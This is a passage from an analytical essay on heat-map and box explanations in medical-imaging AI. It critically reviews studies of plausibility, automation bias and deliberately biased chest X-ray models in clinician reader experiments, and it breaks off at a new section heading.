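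Theorem 1 is mathematically sound, but complementary performance is still possible with uninformative maps, because clinicians often know which cases they find hard. Suppose a doctor is right on 95 per cent of easy scans and 55 per cent of hard ones, in equal numbers, and the AI is right on 80 per cent of both. A doctor who trusts their own reading on easy scans and the AI on hard ones will be right 87.5 per cent of the time without using a map. The theorem doesn't cover this doctor because it applies only when acceptance of the AI's prediction depends solely on the map's plausibility. Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge that they modelled only the simplest arrangement.

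The formulas' estimates can also be too optimistic, because doctors and models often get the same scans wrong. When all 29 neurosurgeons who finished the reader study gave the same wrong grade as the AI, replacing the AI's grade with their own would not have corrected the error.

Earlier experiments are consistent with the ceiling that Theorem 1 describes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues observe that previous studies found gains from explanations only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. Persuading people to follow a better AI would produce the same pattern.

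### The argument against plausibility as a goal

Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that developers should stop using plausibility to select or train explanation methods. One purpose of an explanation is to expose a model's mistakes and the shortcuts it has learned. Developers who favor methods whose maps match a doctor's expectations are favoring methods that hide both. They compare explanations to peer reviewers, who would be of little use if journals rewarded them for making every manuscript look good.

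The paper quantifies the harm with an example in which a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its developer switches to a method with more plausible maps, which leads doctors to accept an extra 5 per cent of predictions. If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a tenth of those predictions are wrong, so doctors accept additional errors in 0.5 per cent of cases. This calculation is correct, but doctors also accept additional right answers in 4.5 per cent of cases. If they would have been right on fewer than nine in ten of those extra cases alone, the switch raises their accuracy. The example therefore doesn't establish that plausible maps make patients worse off on average. The better objection is that the gain comes from deferring to the AI, which a hospital could achieve without a map, and that the doctor loses a way of noticing when the AI is wrong.

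The paper also reanalyses the 370 brain-scan predictions from the 16-method evaluation. It counts a map as misleading if the map is highly plausible but the model gives the true grade a low probability. Methods whose maps were more plausible on average produced a higher percentage of misleading maps, and the rank correlation was strong.

Arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same result, because a method that puts more colour inside the tumour on every scan will also do so on the scans the model gets wrong. Useless maps also do well on this measure. Grad-CAM put so little colour inside the tumour that its maps could hardly mislead anyone by this definition, but they couldn't reassure anyone about a correct grade either. A developer who only minimised misleading maps might still choose it. The tendency was the same among the five most faithful of the 16 methods, but five were too few for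 a statistical test.

The result shows that methods with more plausible maps did not get their high averages mainly from correct predictions. The medians also support this. A developer who chose by plausibility would pick DeepLift or guided Grad-CAM, which had medians above 0.8 for correct predictions, and would pass over occlusion, the method that best separated correct from incorrect predictions.

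The evidence that plausible maps persuade doctors is weaker. The neurosurgeons gave maps an average rating of 6.45 out of 10 when their final grade matched the AI's and 3.82 when it didn't. The paper adjusts for how easy each scan was and concludes that plausible maps increase agreement. But the neurosurgeons hardly ever changed a grade after seeing the AI's map, so the maps can't have caused much of the agreement. The ratings may have reflected whether the doctors already agreed with the AI. A later experiment with radiologists measured the effect of misleading explanations more directly.

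The paper goes too far in treating a plausible explanation for a wrong prediction as always invalid. This view relies on an analogy with deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion, but medical evidence does not guarantee a diagnosis. When a model mistakes the opacities of influenza for COVID-19, a faithful map will highlight them. The map is misleading by the paper's definition, but a better heat-map method could not have prevented it. Ambiguous images will produce some misleading maps, and to eliminate them all, a developer would have to make the maps less faithful.

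### What can be said for plausible maps

Many researchers still think an explanation should be plausible. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility on its list of desirable properties because it makes explanations easier to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that people need plausibility to make sense of an explanation, and so to find it intelligible and useful. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, calls plausibility the most fundamental property of a valid explanation and necessary for every purpose.

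The neurosurgeons' comments support the claim that plausible maps are easier to use. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept this but deny that plausibility is necessary for understanding. In their example, software that tells bees from flies highlights a patch that means nothing to the viewer, but the patch can become understandable if the software adds a few words describing the feature. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and colleagues compare a good explanation to an alien who speaks human language without needing to use a human's exact words.

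Not every purpose requires a plausible map. Maps helped to expose the fault in the COVID-19 detectors because they highlighted letters on the film. A method whose maps always stayed inside the lungs would have given the developers more plausible maps but less chance of finding the fault.

Another defence is that plausible maps may indicate that a model has learned medically sensible features. Jin, Li and Hamarneh partly agree. If a developer keeps the heat-map method fixed and improves the model, perhaps by training it on features that doctors consider important, a rise in plausibility may reflect a better model. But if the developer changes only the method, any rise in plausibility comes from the method, because the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

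This distinction is the most useful part of their argument, because developers and vendors usually choose between methods for a model they have already trained. The argument still overstates the value of training for plausibility, because a network penalised when its map highlights the wrong area may keep using a marker in the corner of the image. More plausible maps are evidence of better features only if the maps stay faithful throughout training, which has to be tested.

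*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) goes further and argues that plausibility scores provide no useful information about a model's inner workings, because human knowledge does not depend on the model. This is too strong. If a faithful map highlights the ventricles, comparing it with a surgeon's outline shows that the model is relying on something a surgeon would not. Without evidence that the map is faithful, the comparison cannot show this. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls for explanations that are both plausible and faithful, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful one can deceive users about how a model works. That is a sensible position for a developer comparing models.

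A doctor who wants to catch errors needs more than a faithful and plausible map, since the influenza map is both and its prediction is wrong. Researchers have to measure informative plausibility separately, on cases the model gets wrong, which is hard when a good model makes few errors on a small test set. Showing a few attractive maps in a paper does not measure it. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), another systematic review, describes this as a common way of evaluating explanations and notes that the examples may be cherry-picked.

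A neurosurgeon who asks for colour on the tumour presumably wants a model that uses the tumour. Developers may feel they should give doctors maps that match their judgment, but switching to a heat-map method that produces more plausible maps doesn't change what the model uses. Jin, Li and Hamarneh distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in the system, and argue that trust in the system grows when doctors can predict its failures. They suggest publishing how often misleading maps occur, as drug labels list side effects, and displaying the second most likely diagnosis with its own map for comparison. They did not test either suggestion. The second looks promising for glioma grading because, if the maps for grade IV and a lower grade highlight the same rim, the surgeon can see that the location of the colour does not favour either grade.

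## Boxes and example images shown to 220 physicians

The neurosurgeons' reader study could hardly test whether plausible explanations persuade clinicians to accept wrong predictions, because the AI was wrong on only three scans. In 2022, Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood of Johns Hopkins University led a larger experiment on chest X-rays, in which the team chose which advice would be wrong and how the software would explain it. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* presents the result as a warning that physicians may rely too much on AI when it points to a specific area, but the data support only part of that warning.

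### Marks made by radiologists

The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in doing so. Three quarters of the 220 were residents, doctors still training in their specialty. Each physician reviewed eight cases online. For each case, they read a short clinical history, opened the X-ray in a viewer and then saw the advice of "ChestAId", supposedly an AI tool about as good as experts. They could accept, modify or reject the advice before giving a final diagnosis.

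Each physician received correct advice on six cases, chosen at random, and wrong advice on two. The software also displayed a confidence between 65 and 94 per cent, which the team set at random, so it did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

Some physicians saw a bounding box around the region that supposedly led to the AI's advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. The study calls the boxes local explanations and the example images global ones.

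ChestAId was a fictional AI system. The cases and advice came from an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), for which radiologists had written both the right and the wrong diagnoses. Three radiologists then drew the boxes and chose the example images for Prinster's team, for both right and wrong advice, trying to imitate a realistic, high-performing system.

An expert placed every box to fit the diagnosis, so the experiment tests plausible marks rather than a model's real maps. A real heat map may fall on a laterality marker or on healthy tissue, which gives the physician a reason to doubt the advice. If the boxes for wrong advice looked about as sensible as those for correct advice, a sensible-looking box was no evidence that the advice was right. It could still help a physician by showing where to look.

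### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after correct advice | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Right diagnosis after wrong advice | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high with boxes as with example images, after adjustment for differences between physicians (p < 0.001). Physicians also spent about a sixth less time on the advice when it came with a box. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with boxes, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

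The team acknowledges that it may have had too few readings with wrong advice to detect an effect. A rough calculation that treats the readings as independent gives a range from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. The published standard errors, about one point for each percentage, are too small. They match a calculation based on all 1,735 readings in the study, but the two groups had only 191 and 238 readings, which gives standard errors of about three points.

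Physicians' accuracy depended far more on whether the advice was right than on how the software explained it. Accuracy was 69 points lower after wrong advice than after correct advice in the group shown boxes, and 59 points lower in the group shown example images. The team chose at random which cases came with wrong advice, so harder cases can't explain these gaps.

After wrong advice, 76 per cent of diagnoses in the group with boxes were wrong. Overreliance was probably somewhat lower, because this figure includes cases where a physician rejected a false pneumonia diagnosis but then chose another wrong one.

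Two of the 16 pieces of advice were that the X-ray was normal, so they had no abnormality to put a box around. Excluding them changes each of the four percentages by less than one point.

### What "simple trust" measures

To investigate why boxes improved accuracy and saved time, Prinster's team devised a measure called simple trust, which is how far the final diagnosis agrees with the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering that advice. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick disagreement gives a large negative one, and a slow decision either way gives a score near zero. In a simplified version where acceptance counts as 100 and rejection as −100, a physician who accepts after 10 seconds scores 10, one who accepts after 25 seconds scores 4, and one who rejects after 10 seconds scores −10.

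Simple trust, which the team describes as roughly "reliance without verification", was 1.32 points higher with boxes than with example images (p = 0.048). The increase was almost the same for correct advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32), and the team warns that boxes may increase overreliance. Paul Yi, a radiologist and one of the senior authors, told RSNA that boxes guide the physician directly to the area of concern. An example image takes longer to use because the physician has to compare two X-rays and work out what they have in common. A box saves that effort whether or not the advice is right, which would explain why simple trust rose in both conditions.

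The score does not show that physicians skipped verification, because it combines agreement with speed. Suppose three quarters of physicians accept wrong advice and the rest reject it, whichever explanation they see. The average score in the simplified version is 2.1 if each physician takes 23.5 seconds and 2.6 if each takes 19.6 seconds, even though their decisions are the same. The shorter time may also reflect faster checking, since looking for pneumonia inside a box takes less time than searching the whole film.

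The evidence that boxes increase overreliance comes mainly from physicians' speed, because their accuracy with wrong advice did not clearly fall. That evidence would be stronger if the study had also shown that physicians with boxes looked less often at the rest of the X-ray.

Physicians who saw boxes did not rate the advice as significantly more useful (p = 0.37) or report significantly more confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.90). A hospital that surveyed its staff about the two designs might therefore find no preference, even though one produced better diagnoses when the advice was right.

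### Radiologists and other physicians

When the AI's advice was correct, the benefit of boxes over example images depended on the physician's training and the AI's stated confidence. Physicians outside radiology benefited only when that confidence was high (80 to 94 per cent), while radiologists showed a clear benefit only when it was low (65 to 79 per cent).

The team suggests that physicians outside radiology were especially swayed by high-confidence AI advice with a box, while radiologists were especially sceptical of example images presented with low confidence. But the boxes and images changed along with the confidence percentage. High-confidence boxes fitted the abnormality more tightly, and high-confidence example images showed more classic forms of the disease, while low-confidence ones were subtle. A radiologist may have distrusted the subtle image and ignored the percentage, and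 the experiment can't separate the two effects. The pattern also comes only from cases where the advice was correct, so it doesn't show which physicians would catch more errors.

Radiologists did distinguish better between correct and wrong advice when they rated it. On a usefulness scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, compared with a difference of 0.39 points for the other physicians.

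### Two cases with opposite results

The effect of a box on wrong advice varied between cases, as two of the eight illustrate.

| Case and advice | Right diagnosis with boxes | Right diagnosis with example images |
|---|---|---|
| Case 2, correct advice: dislocated joint between collarbone and breastbone | 75 of 75 (100%) | 85 of 90 (94%) |
| Case 2, wrong advice: pleural plaque | 3 of 23 (13%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
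| Case 6, correct advice: rib fracture | 45 of 70 (64%) | 42 of 91 (46%) |
| Case 6, wrong advice: lung nodule | 6 of 27 (22%) | 2 of 31 (6%) |

In case 2, the wrong advice was a pleural plaque, a thickened patch on the lining of the lung. With a box, 87 per cent of physicians gave a wrong diagnosis, compared with 70 per cent of those who saw an example image. In case 6, the wrong advice was a lung nodule, and 78 per cent of physicians gave a wrong diagnosis with a box, compared with 94 per cent with an example image.

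The position of the false finding may explain the contrast. A box around a supposed plaque could draw attention away from the dislocated joint. In case 6, overlapping ribs can look like a nodule, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so a box around the false nodule may have led some physicians to examine the ribs and notice the fracture. This is a guess based on the diagnoses, and neither difference would be statistically significant on its own.

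Physicians with boxes did better after correct advice in seven of the eight cases, a fairly consistent benefit. After wrong advice, they did better in four cases and worse in four. The effect then may depend on whether the box happens to lead the physician towards the real abnormality.

### How often the advice is wrong

Whether boxes improve accuracy overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. The table below is calculated from the study's point estimates and is not a further result. The 25 per cent row matches the study, where one in four pieces of advice was wrong.

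| Share of advice that is wrong | AI alone | Physicians with boxes | Physicians with example images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 85.9% | 79.4% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| 75% | 25.0% | 40.9% | 40.9% |

If w is the share of wrong advice, the advantage of boxes in percentage points is

$$7.5(1-w)-2.5w=7.5-10w.$$

Boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall until three quarters of the advice is wrong, and no hospital would use a system with that error rate. Even if boxes lowered accuracy by 11 points when the advice was wrong, the pessimistic end of the rough range, they would lead to more correct diagnoses until about 41 per cent of the advice was wrong. So a design can increase overreliance and still improve diagnosis overall, as the persuasive map did in the invented example near the start.

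The calculation assumes that physicians would react to each piece of advice the same way however often the AI was wrong, but they would probably become warier as they noticed more errors. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although missing a collapsed lung is usually worse than reporting a harmless plaque.

With the study's mix of correct and incorrect AI advice, physicians shown boxes were about as accurate as the AI alone, and physicians shown example images were less accurate. The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show how accurate either group would have been unaided.

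### Marked advice compared with unmarked advice

Every physician in Prinster's experiment saw some kind of explanation, so boxes may have helped, or the example images may have confused people who would have done well with plain advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with the same eight cases. The 223 physicians received written findings and a diagnosis for each case, and the advice was always correct. For four cases, chosen at random for each physician, the X-ray also had arrows that a radiologist had placed to point to the relevant area.

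The analysis covered six cases, because one X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark, and a technical fault removed the arrows from another. The arrows raised the accuracy of the 117 physicians outside radiology by 5.7 percentage points (p = 0.042). The 106 radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Their accuracy was already close to the maximum, though the arrows seemed to help them on the hardest case. Both groups were most accurate when the advice had arrows and was labelled as coming from an AI, with 86.8 per cent for the physicians outside radiology and 94.6 per cent for the radiologists.

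This supports the view that marks help physicians use correct advice, especially physicians with less training in reading X-rays. But all the advice was correct, so a diagnosis was counted as right if it agreed with the advice and wrong if it didn't. A physician who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100 per cent. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the arrows helped physicians see the abnormality or only made the advice more persuasive.

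The ratings barely help decide between the two. Physicians outside radiology rated marked advice 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the arrows barely changed either group's confidence in its own diagnosis. Gaube's team had expected confidence to rise, as it might have if the arrows had let physicians confirm the finding for themselves.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists also did better with heat maps from a real model than with unexplained advice. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without disease) was 83.8 per cent with heat maps and 79.1 per cent without. Results across medicine are less consistent. Of the 13 studies in the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that measured how explanations affected performance,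 five found an improvement, six found no change and two found a decline.

### How many physicians follow wrong advice without a mark?

Physicians often accept wrong advice even when no mark on the image supports it. In the 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine the same eight cases without marks. They included correct advice with six cases and wrong advice with two, and labeled all of it as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. The supposed source made no significant difference.

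| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Followed one (the remainder) | 44.2% | 40.9% |

These shares imply that radiologists followed about 50 per cent of the wrong advice and other physicians about 62 per cent. Gaube and colleagues call physicians who followed both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical". But even if all radiologists were equally likely to be misled, with a 50 per cent chance of following each piece, about a quarter would follow both and a quarter would reject both. The actual shares are only slightly higher, so the study is weak evidence that some radiologists are consistently more gullible than others. The evidence for a difference between radiologists and other physicians is stronger.

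Comparing the two experiments directly can't show what the boxes added, because they scored answers differently. The 2021 study counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong, while Prinster's team required the correct diagnosis. This difference could explain much of the gap between the 38 to 50 per cent accuracy implied by the 2021 shares and the 24 to 26 per cent in Prinster's experiment.

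In the 2021 study, physicians' ratings of advice also differed from how they acted on it. Radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. They rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.4 points lower for the other physicians, but they still followed half of the wrong advice. Some radiologists may have sensed that the advice was poor without being sure enough to overrule it.

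A more recent study also found that more expert readers accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the experiment from Seoul, published in August 2026, in which ten readers saw a language model's diagnoses and written reasons for 100 chest cases. Better-written reasons made readers more likely to accept both correct and wrong suggestions.

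### Which kind of error does more harm?

*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) compared marked with unmarked AI advice, which the X-ray studies did not do. In this experiment, 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees looked for bleeding inside the skull in 50 head CT cases. Each participant read every case in three separate sessions: without AI, with unmarked advice and with marked advice. The marks reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding. They did not shorten reading time, so boxes may have saved time in Prinster's experiment because the example images were slow to use.

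Prinster's figures for the chest X-rays suggest that overreliance did more harm than underreliance, the opposite of the study's conclusion. Physicians with boxes made 42 wrong diagnoses after correct advice and 146 after wrong advice, although only a quarter of the advice was wrong. The physicians would probably have made some of the 146 errors without any advice, but more than 100 would have to be of this kind for underreliance to have caused more errors than overreliance.

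The balance depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. In Prinster's experiment, physicians misdiagnosed 7.2 per cent of cases after correct advice with a box and 76.4 per cent after wrong advice. At these rates, most errors would follow correct advice only if the AI was wrong less than about 9 per cent of the time. The less accurate a hospital's AI is, the more the hospital needs marks that help physicians reject its advice rather than marks that persuade them to accept it.

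## Heat maps that reveal a biased model to hospital clinicians

In Prinster's experiment, radiologists drew the boxes to look sensible even when the advice was wrong, so physicians had little chance of using them to catch an error. A University of Michigan team led by Sarah Jabbour gave clinicians a much better chance in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The team deliberately built biased models whose heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bone or body fat, so a clinician who checked the maps should have noticed that something was wrong.

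US regulators had hoped clinicians would make this kind of check. Food and Drug Administration guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

### Three biased models

The 457 participants were physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) had contributed.

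Participants assessed the first two cases without AI, which gave a baseline. In the next six, the software showed a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. Three of these cases used a standard model and three used a biased one, and the participants did not know which was which. The ninth case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the scores with heat maps and 231 to see the scores alone. Grad-CAM generated the maps, and the software displayed one only when a score was above 50, according to the trial registration as reproduced by Syfrah.

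Each clinician saw predictions from one of three biased models. One gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or over. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. The patient's other two scores came from the standard model.

The university's article shows a map from the standard model, which highlights the left lung of a patient with pneumonia, and one from the biased model, which highlights the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient without pneumonia. The team had trained the biased model to predict age, which affects bone density, and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Michael Sjoding, one of the senior researchers, explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the map for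 the heart failure model highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious.

The experiment's heat maps therefore had much of the informative plausibility that Jin and colleagues did not find in 16 heat-map methods. The experiment tested whether seeing an implausible map would change what clinicians did.

A biased model can still be right, since an 85-year-old may well have pneumonia. A clinician who noticed that the heat map highlighted the bones should therefore have ignored the model's score and relied on the rest of the case. If every clinician had done this, accuracy should have returned to about the baseline.

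### How much accuracy the maps recovered

The accuracies for the four AI conditions come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Condition | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
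| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians lost 11.3 points of accuracy with the biased model, and the heat maps recovered 2.3 of them. The interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have done nothing or may have recovered as much as three fifths of the loss. They were not enough, because clinicians who saw them were still clearly less accurate than at baseline.

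Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This would be expected if clinicians followed the biased scores, which could only be wrong by indicating a disease that was absent.

Accuracy on the affected diagnosis may have fallen by much more than 11.3 points. The registered measure of accuracy counts all three judgements for each patient, but the model was biased on only one. If the published figures follow that definition and the other two judgements were as accurate as at baseline, accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

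With the standard model, clinicians who saw maps were 1.5 points more accurate than those who did not. That gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either group's result, so it is weak evidence that maps help when the model is sound.

The baseline cases always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with baseline. This doesn't affect the comparison between clinicians with and without maps, because the team randomly assigned which clinicians saw maps.

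The team registered the trial in October 2023, nine months after it finished collecting data, so the registration can't prove which analyses the team had planned in advance. But the registered hypothesis was that the maps would partly restore accuracy, and the team reported a non-significant result. It is unlikely to have done so if it had chosen its analyses to support the hypothesis.

A hospital deciding whether to use such a model would also need to know how many of its patients the bias affects. If b is the share affected, the published estimates imply that AI without maps lowers average accuracy when

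$$11.3\,b>2.9\,(1-b),$$

which means when b is above about 20 per cent. With maps, the corresponding figure is about 33 per cent, though the difference between the two thresholds is as uncertain as the maps' benefit. An average also hides who is harmed. On a ward for elderly patients, the pneumonia model's bias could affect nearly everyone, while a hospital-wide figure might still show an improvement.

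### Why clinicians did not catch the bias

Clinicians using the biased model were slightly more accurate with heat maps than without them, and the interval makes a loss of more than 2.7 points unlikely. If clinicians had taken any heat map as a sign of competent software, the maps should have made them follow the model more often and lowered their accuracy further. The maps are therefore unlikely to have strongly persuaded clinicians on average, although they may have reassured some and warned others.

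Clinicians may also have failed to understand the maps. AuntMinnie reports that 66.7 per cent of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased according to patient demographics. Someone who did not know this might see colour on the collarbones and conclude that the map was a little inaccurate. To distrust the score, they would need to know that the colour marks what raised it and that pneumonia does not appear in bones. To suspect that the model was biased by age, they would also need to know that bone density is a clue to age.

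Clinicians' own reports are a poor guide to whether they understand a heat map well enough to spot a biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 97 participants from several specialties rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust. The review found that heat maps generally did well on such ratings, but that the most rigorous studies were less favourable.

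The participants were not radiologists, so limited skill with X-rays is another possible reason. This seems a weak explanation for the pneumonia model, because any hospital clinician knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. Limited skill may matter more when a map is harder to read. Testing this explanation would require giving the same cases to radiologists.

Some maps may have looked nearly plausible. On a frontal chest X-ray, the ribs cross the lungs and the spine lies behind the heart. Grad-CAM produces coarse patches, so a clinician could mistake colour on a rib for colour on the lung behind it. In the published example, the colour is more clearly outside the lungs, but other maps may have been less obvious. Researchers could ask clinicians to rate every map, then check whether those who gave a map a low rating also rejected the score.

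Finally, clinicians may have paid little attention to the maps. They had a full case to read, and the neurosurgeons in the glioma study seldom asked for a map when they had the choice.

Measuring accuracy alone can't distinguish between these last four explanations, because under each of them the maps would change accuracy little. They call for different remedies, though. Training might help clinicians who misunderstand the maps, but a clearer display would be more useful if colour on a rib looks like colour on the lung. In another experiment, implausible maps did help readers reject errors, so the failure is not inevitable.

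### Objections to the experiment

Jabbour's team acknowledged that an online survey differs from hospital work and that the participants were younger than average. Clinicians may well take more care with a real patient. But Khera, Simon and Ross (2023), who wrote the accompanying editorial, *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, expect time pressure to worsen automation bias, AuntMinnie reports. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice over one's own judgement. The survey can't show which effect would be stronger on a ward.

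The study tested clinicians who decide on treatment, who are likely users of a tool that estimates the cause of respiratory failure. The researchers accept that radiologists might have understood the maps better. But if only radiologists could use the maps, that would still be a problem for a hospital that gave them to everyone.

The participants also saw only one style of map and had little experience with it. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians may need more training with explanations, and that images may convey what a model is doing less well than text. The result therefore applies to Grad-CAM maps without a written description and to readers without special training.

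The biases were also unusually crude, which should have made them easier to catch. Jenna Wiens, another of the senior researchers, gives a subtler example in the university's article. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn to associate being female with a lower risk. It would then wrongly give low scores to women who have the disease. Software that displays maps only for scores above 50 would show no map for those errors.

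A clinician who used the pneumonia model for months might notice that it gave every patient over 80 a high score, but each participant saw only three biased cases, which is little evidence of a pattern. A developer could find the same fault before release, without a heat map, by comparing the model's errors in older and younger patients. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that she recommends this kind of validation, and her team concluded that clinicians may not be able to safeguard against flawed AI.

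Khera and colleagues similarly warn that deferring to a model may benefit patients for whom it works well and harm those for whom it is inaccurate. Clinicians would need to know which patients are in which group, and a heat map of a single X-ray is an indirect way to find out.

### Treatment decisions and hidden predictions

A wrong diagnosis harms patients mostly through the treatment that follows. The clinicians in the 2023 experiment also chose treatments, which the registration lists as a secondary outcome. The same group later measured in detail how wrong diagnoses affect treatment, in an experiment without heat maps. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The correct treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous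 diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

The errors were a real model's own, not the result of a built-in bias. The experiment also tested an alternative to asking clinicians to spot errors. In one group, the software hid predictions it classed as potentially harmful and told the clinician that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the diagnoses with such predictions.

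| Condition | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The last two columns are the false positive and false negative rates. Showing the predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points (p < 0.001), about as much as the biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy. Hiding them brought unneeded treatment back to about its usual level, but clinicians still withheld needed treatment more often than they did without AI (p < 0.05). They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this.

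The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so the software removed every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. No hospital system could do this. Even with this advantage, treatment accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Hiding predictions may work better than adding heat maps, but no direct comparison supports that yet.

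### Would training help?

Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the 2023 experiment, told The Hospitalist that researchers should study how to train clinicians to recognise AI's uses and limits. Most obviously, such training would teach clinicians to ask which part of the image the heat map highlights, whether the suspected disease could appear there, and what else the model might be detecting.

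Experience with AI seems to give clinicians little protection against wrong predictions. In the 2025 study, wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 9 points among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 among the 181 who had not. Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. The experienced group also contained more physicians and older clinicians, so its smaller drop may have had nothing to do with experience with AI.

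Experience made more difference when the software hid its predictions. The rate of withheld treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians new to such tools but by only 2 among experienced ones. Perhaps people learn what a missing prediction means more easily than they learn to recognise a wrong one.

A general warning may not be enough, since heat maps did not help even the warned participants in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. In training, clinicians would probably have to practice with maps from both sound and biased models and then see the right answers.

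Telling clinicians what to look for in each case may be a more promising approach. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recorded the gaze of 56 medical students and doctors as they looked for pleural effusion on 24 chest X-rays, with AI advice that was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card with no heat map that named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung.

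When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the cards looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray. This is evidence that they checked more, which accuracy scores don't measure. It is weaker evidence that they caught more errors, since a reader can look at the right place for longer and still accept the wrong answer. The wrong advice always came with the same six X-rays, so features of those images could also have affected how people examined them.

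Clinicians received no training in reading heat maps in either Han's experiment or the Michigan follow-up, so the effect of such training remains unknown. A study of this training would need to count the correct predictions that clinicians reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, because teaching them to distrust odd maps could make them rely too little on correct predictions.

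## Heat maps, written reasons and both together

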